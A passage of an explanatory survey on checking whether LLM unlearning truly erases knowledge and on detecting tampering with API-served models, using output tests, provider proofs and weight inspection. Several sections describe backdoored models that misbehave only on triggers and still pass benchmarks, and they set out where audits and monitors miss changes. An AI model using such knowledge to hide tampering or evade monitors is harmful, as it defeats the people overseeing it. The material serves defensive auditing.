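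Brief retraining also teaches the model something new, so even a model that had never seen the forget set would improve. Accuracy on that set ended slightly above the original model's, so some of the gain was new learning. Xu and colleagues did not compare the recovery with that of a model retrained without the forget set. Accuracy on the retain set is better evidence that the knowledge was suppressed rather than erased. At the middle learning rate, it rose from 6.2% to 65.0% after training on the forget set alone. That data could hardly have taught the model so much about other texts, so most of the ability must have survived.

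Tests that barely change the weights, such as new prompts, worked examples or lower precision, did not restore models whose scores had collapsed in this reversible way. Failing to recover knowledge with prompts is therefore weak evidence that it is gone.

Membership inference was also misleading. The ruined model's score rose from 26% to 74.5% after retraining, above the original model's 70.8%, although the model still got almost everything wrong. The score measures whether an attacker can tell forgotten texts from retained ones, and a useless model can still assign them different probabilities.

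### One case that did not come back

Xu and colleagues found one apparent case of lasting, targeted forgetting, with a method called WAGLE that changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set. WAGLE cut Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 37.8%, and retraining on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. A stronger version cut accuracy to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it to 31.5%.

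Xu and colleagues call this only "seemingly" irreversible. Neither test retrained the model on the forgotten texts, and in their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of those texts was enough to restore performance. Accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep also ended 7 to 12 points below the original model's, so the method did noticeable damage beyond the forgotten texts.

Filtering out the unwanted material before training is more direct, because it produces the kind of model that unlearning tries to approximate. How well filtering works depends on how much relevant text the filter misses and how much the model can infer from the rest. Another approach is to train a fresh model to imitate an unlearned one. The fresh model doesn't inherit the old weights, but it can still learn whatever the unlearned model's outputs reveal. Both approaches take far more compute than editing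 a finished model.

Developers could also train separate parts of a model on separate portions of the data, so that a deletion request requires retraining only one part. Xu and colleagues consider this impractical for modern language models because it scales poorly.

### Damage that the usual scores miss

A retain score measures performance only on the questions in the test. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) reports tests with two sets of questions, one on knowledge close to the forgotten topic and one designed to find less obvious losses. With one unlearning method, performance dropped on both sets, especially the second, while scores on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, barely moved. The pattern was the same whichever of three language models judged the answers.

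Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage from unlearning. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Negative preference optimization and similar methods preserved general multiple-choice scores about as well as methods that scramble internal features, but did much worse on general questions that required a written answer. They also left almost no hazardous knowledge in the model's written answers. But a model that has trouble writing any useful answer will reveal little whether or not it has forgotten the knowledge. Evaluators need to test written answers on unrelated topics to distinguish forgetting from this broader damage.

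Internal comparisons can help evaluators decide what to test. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) describes a way to find features that change during unlearning and use descriptions of those features to predict which other abilities will suffer. *PreUnlearn* proposes checking the forget set for likely side effects before unlearning begins. Evaluators still need to confirm either prediction by asking the model questions on the affected topics.

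### What each claim needs

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three levels of forgetting: suppressed behavior, weakened internal representations, and equivalence to a retrained model. Claims about usability, recovery, and side effects need separate evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model no longer gives the answer | Tests with varied wording and both multiple-choice and written answers, compared with chance or a retrained model |
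| The internal trace is weaker | A measurement that has moved from the original model's value toward the retrained reference's |
| The model can't readily use what remains | Restoration tests on the original output layer, with suitable controls |
| The knowledge does not come back easily | Brief retraining on the forgotten data that works no faster than it does on a retrained model, with other abilities intact |
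| Nothing else was damaged | Tests on neighboring topics, unrelated topics and written answers |
| The model is as if it had never seen the data | Results within the range of several retrained models on all of these tests, for both the forget and retain sets |

Even the last kind of evidence isn't proof, because a different test might still find a trace of the knowledge. For knowledge a large model learned in its original training, developers usually have no reference model retrained without it. They can test whether the model gives the answer and whether the knowledge returns easily, but they can't show that the model is equivalent to one that never learned it.

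## Can tampering with a model be detected from its outputs?

An auditor can often detect tampering from a model's outputs, but only by comparing them with something the auditor trusts, such as the outputs of a clean copy or a record of the model's earlier outputs. Tampering here means any undisclosed change, including a provider rounding the weights to save money or someone retraining the model to misbehave. Output tests can show that a model has changed, but usually not how. A model that passes may still have changed in ways that affect its outputs too slightly or too rarely for the test to detect.

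### What an auditor can see

Most people use large models through an API, a service that runs the model on a company's servers and returns its output. An endpoint is one model as offered by one company. An auditor may have any of three kinds of access:

- **Text only.** The auditor can send prompts and read the replies.
- **Token probabilities.** The endpoint also returns log probabilities for its most likely tokens. According to Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top 20 in March 2025, while Anthropic and Mistral returned none. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, obtained them from 164 of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models.
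- **Full weights.** The auditor can download the model and inspect it directly.

Detection also depends on whether the auditor has a trusted copy of the model. If the weights are public, the auditor can run the original and compare outputs. For a closed model, the best reference is usually the developer's own API or earlier outputs from the same endpoint.

### Why a benchmark score is weak evidence

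A damaged model often shows few outward signs, and its benchmark score can stay about the same while many of its answers change. According to *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), benchmark audits also usually record only the model's most likely answer to short questions, whereas users often sample from the model's probabilities and ask for long texts.

In the earlier worked example, damage lowered the probability of "Mary" from 0.95 to 0.73 without changing the most likely answer. But in 100 sampled answers, "Mary" would appear about 73 times instead of 95. The log probability would fall from −0.05 to −0.31, which could be visible in a single measurement.

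Benchmarks are even less useful against a change that affects only certain inputs. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) compared harmlessly fine-tuned models with versions that misbehaved only under one condition. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the two 8-billion-parameter models scored within 0.3 points of each other. On XSTest, a safety test, the tampered models scored higher. Both benchmarks average scores over ordinary inputs, on which the tampered models behaved normally.

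Two other simple checks fail. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit version, and accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. Similar classifiers had reached about 98% on text from different models. Asking a model to identify itself may reveal its family, but direct questions about its size or precision got correct answers less than 5% of the time.

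### Comparing two sets of samples

Model equality testing checks whether two sources produce the same distribution of text. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected about 10 continuations per prompt from each source. They measured the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions, out of 50, at which both had the same token. The distance between sources A and B is

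distance = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

where each similarity is an average over pairs of continuations of the same prompt. If continuations from the same source match at 12 positions on average and those from different sources match at 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18, or 6. For identical sources it should be close to zero.

The auditor can shuffle the samples between the two sources many times, recomputing the distance each time, to see how large a distance could arise by chance. The test flags the endpoint if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, which keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5%.

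With about 250 samples from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included quantization and watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical mark in the text. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the model was trained on code and the test used Wikipedia text.

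Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints serving four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. They found that 11 deviated from the weights Meta had released. If all 31 endpoints were unmodified, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce only one or two such results, so most of the deviations were probably real. Some endpoints differed more from the original than a different model would have.

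The test is less reliable for small changes. Cai and colleagues found that it detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. A pass also applies only to the prompts tested. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test in an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and warns against treating a pass as proof that a service is honest.

### Ranking a response among the trusted copy's own

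The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one response per prompt from the endpoint, but many from a trusted copy of the model that the auditor runs. To score a response, the auditor looks up each token's rank in the trusted copy's predictions, where the most likely token has rank 1, and averages the logarithms of these ranks. Less predictable responses therefore score higher.

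Suppose the endpoint's response scores 0.50 and ten responses from the trusted copy score

0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.90

Seven are lower and one is tied. The position of the endpoint's response is

r = (number lower + U × number tied) / 10

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If U is 0.5, r is (7 + 0.5)/10, or 0.75.

We can learn almost nothing from one position, because the trusted copy would often produce a response that ranks this high. If the endpoint runs the same model, the positions from many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard statistical test, the Cramér–von Mises test, measures how far they are from an even spread. With four prompts, an even spread would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Positions of 0.75, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 would suggest that the endpoint's responses are less predictable than the trusted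 copy's.

Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts with 100 trusted responses each, and set the false-alarm rate at 5%. They also considered providers that switch models for only some requests. The table gives the detection rate averaged over all shares of switched requests, from none to all. Model equality testing was also limited to 100 requests to the endpoint.

| Model | 4-bit version, rank test | 4-bit version, equality test | 8-bit version, rank test | 8-bit version, equality test |
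|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

A useless test would score about 0.05, the false-alarm rate, so both tests mostly missed 8-bit rounding. The rank test was much better at detecting when the provider had added a hidden instruction that weakened the model's safety rules, scoring 0.86 to 0.90.

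Hardware limits how small a change these tests can reliably detect. When the researchers ran the same weights on a different type of graphics processor, the rank test raised a false alarm in 6% to 9% of trials and the equality test in 8% to 14%. Formatting can have a much larger effect. One provider's copy of Mistral failed the equality test every time because its replies lacked a leading space. After the researchers restored the space, it failed 21% of the time.

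The rank test uses ordinary prompts, which makes the audit harder for a provider to recognize. The test needs token probabilities from a trusted copy of the model, so auditors can use it only for models they can run themselves. Zhu and colleagues have not tested it against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

### Tracking one token's probability

Log probabilities carry much more information than sampled text. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send an endpoint the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They average each token's log probability over ten requests and compare it with the average from ten earlier requests. The test statistic is the mean absolute change across tokens. For example, if three tokens change by 0.02, 0.10 and 0.06, the statistic is 0.06. They then shuffle the 20 requests between the two groups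 many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a change that large.

The log probabilities vary slightly even when the weights stay the same, because rounding depends on which other requests the server handles at the same time and on which processor it uses. Averaging reduces this noise, but a change much smaller than the noise will still go unnoticed.

The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The alterations were fine-tuning, pruning and random noise, some of them very slight. The researchers also compared the method with model equality testing and with a question-by-question comparison of accuracy on 100 algebra questions. AUC is the chance that an altered model looks more suspicious than an unaltered one. The last column assumes one sample per prompt each hour at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

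| Test | AUC | Tokens sent and received per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges for the first two tests overlap, so their difference in AUC may be due to chance, but one test costs far more than the other. The algebra result shows that benchmark questions can reveal small changes if the auditor asks each one repeatedly and compares the answers question by question.

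Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It reliably detected pruning of about 0.1% of the weights, compared with about 6% for the algebra questions and about 50% for equality testing. All three tests had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 7 of 10 providers. They flagged a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Nobody knows the true number of changes, so detection and false-alarm rates can't be calculated from this study. Two providers replied that they could not share details of the suspected changes. One alert probably reflected only a change in how the service turned tokens into text, because the probabilities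 had stayed the same.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that works without log probabilities. The auditor looks for prompts on which two tokens are tied for most likely, because answers with the smallest margins are the first to change. The auditor then samples at a low temperature, which exaggerates small differences between logits. If a change puts one of two tied tokens ahead by 0.1 logits, its probability rises from 50% to only 52.5% at a temperature of 1, but to 73% at a temperature of 0.1. The method performed about as well as the best ones that use log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of existing methods.

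### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models are poor at choosing at random, and different models favor different answers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 trials, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47. Bruckner asked 165 models ten kinds of random-choice questions in four languages. Each model's 40 distributions of answers form its fingerprint.

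To verify an endpoint, the auditor compares its fingerprint with one from a trusted source and accepts the endpoint if the distance between them is below a cut-off. A stricter cut-off catches more substitutes but also rejects more genuine models. With the cut-off set so that the rates of missed substitutes and rejected genuine models were equal, both were 7.3% with all 40 questions and 10.6% with eight questions (about 120 requests).

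When substitution is rare, an error rate of 7.3% is too high for a single test to establish that an endpoint serves the wrong model. If 10 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model, the test would catch about 9 of them but also flag about 72 genuine ones. The test is better suited to choosing which endpoints to examine more closely.

Differences between providers add to the noise. The median distance between two halves of one model's answers was 0.14, compared with 0.23 between providers of the same model and 0.46 between different models. For 10 of 34 pairs of providers offering the same model, the distance was larger than between the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The error rates also come from telling different models apart, so they don't show how well the method detects a quantized or slightly retrained copy.

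Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use only five such questions. They collect 50 answers to each question and compare them with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. They tested 240 substitutions among 16 models at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. For the four models they examined in detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. That average covers 15 substitutes for every genuine model, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would lower it by only 0.3 percentage points.

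Changing a model's settings, such as its instructions or how it samples tokens, could also make it fail the test. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish these changes from a change of model.

### Asking the provider for proof

Auditors can detect smaller deviations if the provider cooperates. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose auditing by verifiable computation, in which the provider proves that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the model. The process has four steps:

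1. The provider publishes a commitment to its full-precision model, based on a cryptographic hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. The provider therefore can't swap in another model later.
2. For every request, the provider records the logits behind each token and commits to those too.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, then asks for proof on them after receiving the replies.
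4. The provider recomputes each reply with the committed model, keeping the same tokens, and proves how far the recorded probabilities are from the recomputed ones.

Keeping the tokens the same matters because one different token would send the rest of the text in another direction.

Honest servers also deviate slightly because of rounding. Guo and colleagues measured how often the total variation between the two distributions exceeded 0.1. For Llama-3-70B, this happened on 0.017% of tokens with honest 16-bit computation, 1.7% with 8-bit computation and 11% when an 8-billion-parameter model replaced the original. This measure clearly separates 8-bit from 16-bit computation, unlike most of the text-only tests above.

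Auditing a single request still detects 8-bit computation only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time, depending on the model and task, because the cut-off is very strict. It detects a substituted model 42% to 99% of the time. Repeated audits make up for low detection rates. If a provider cheats on a tenth of requests and the test detects 1% of those, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of detecting at least one.

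Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests cause a false alarm. They observed no false alarms in a few thousand requests, so the estimate depends on a statistical model of rare events.

Recording the logits slowed the servers by 1% or less. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request, which is practical only because auditors check so few requests. The prototype produced its proofs inside a protected area of the processor, so it relied on trusted hardware, although the general method can use purely cryptographic proofs. Random audits are unlikely to catch a provider that cheats on only a handful of requests. If someone tampered with the model before the provider committed to it, every proof would still be valid.

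### Inspecting the weights

An auditor who has the weights and the developer's published hash can hash the weights file and compare the two. If the hashes match, the file is almost certainly identical to the one the developer released, though that doesn't show the released version was sound. If they differ, the file has changed, but the hash doesn't reveal how. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash as completely as retraining the model does.

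Many published models are fine-tuned versions of a base model, so their hashes should differ from the base model's. The auditor needs to know whether the weights changed more than harmless fine-tuning would explain. Pallakonda and colleagues trained a harmless version with the same method and data as the tampered one, minus the harmful examples. They measured weight drift by comparing the distribution of values in each weight matrix with the base model's and taking the largest difference. They measured activation drift with a version of KL divergence on 500 ordinary prompts.

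| Model | Weight drift, harmless / tampered | Ratio | Activation difference, harmless / tampered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 / 0.0067 | 2.20 | 5,877 / 6,136 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 / 0.0410 | 1.46 | 7,521 / 9,021 | 1.20 |

Weight drift separated the two versions at both sizes, even when both had been trained for the same number of steps. Activations barely separated them at 4B, probably in part because the ordinary prompts did not trigger the harmful behavior.

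No fixed cut-off would work for both sizes, because the harmless 8B model drifted about four times as far as the tampered 4B one. The auditor therefore needs to compare the suspect model with a harmless one trained the same way. That requires knowing how the publisher trained the suspect model, which the publisher may not describe accurately. Pallakonda and colleagues have not tested how closely the two training methods must match, and they studied only one model family and one kind of tampering.

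The change in the weights can also give clues about what a model has learned. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's:

ΔW = W after fine-tuning − W before fine-tuning

Zhong and Raghunathan then use singular value decomposition to split ΔW into a sum of simple parts, ordered by size. Each part responds to one direction in its input and writes along one direction in its output. The output directions of the largest parts, called singular vectors, often correspond to behavior that fine-tuning added. For each layer, they take 20 directions from the attention output matrix and 20 from the matrix that writes the MLP's output.

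While the model runs, a monitor records how closely its activations align with each direction and flags any input that falls outside the range seen so far. With t directions, the false-alarm rate after n normal inputs is at most about 2t/n, because the next normal input has a 1 in n chance of setting a new high on any one direction and the same chance of setting a new low. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so about 256,000 normal inputs would guarantee a rate below 1%.

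Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine groups of models with hidden behavior that appeared only when the input contained a trigger. In eight groups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the triggered responses, with false-alarm rates below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words were also common in normal inputs. The monitor also flagged 36% to 95% of responses about topics that three other models had supposedly unlearned, so the weights can reveal what developers tried to remove.

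These directions have no labels, so the auditor has to look for a common theme in the inputs that activate each one strongly. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions were related to emoji, compared with one or two in OLMo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen used emoji in half of its replies to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But this search won't reveal a hidden behavior if none of the auditor's texts contains its trigger.

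### What each auditor can rule out

None of these tests can rule out every kind of tampering. The table shows which kinds a good result makes unlikely, assuming the auditor has enough samples.

| Access | With a trusted reference, a pass makes these unlikely | Still possible | Without a trusted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | A different model; often 4-bit rounding or substantial retraining | 8-bit rounding, occasional substitution, behavior on untested prompts | The auditor can detect only changes since the first test |
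| Token probabilities | Most changes that affect the whole model, including slight retraining | Changes smaller than hardware noise, or ones that don't affect the tested token | The same, though the test is far more sensitive |
| Proof from the provider | Frequent use of another model or of lower precision | Rare cheating | The committed model may itself have been altered |
| Full weights | Any change to the file, if the hashes match | Faults in the original | Results vary widely between models |

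The last entry comes from another test, in which Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to the fine-tuned weights without subtracting those of a base model. The method detected the hidden behavior perfectly in some models and did little better than chance in others.

Without a trusted copy, an auditor can't tell whether someone altered the model before the first test, because every later test can still match the first. Comparing several providers of the same model can show that their outputs differ, but not which provider is serving the original.
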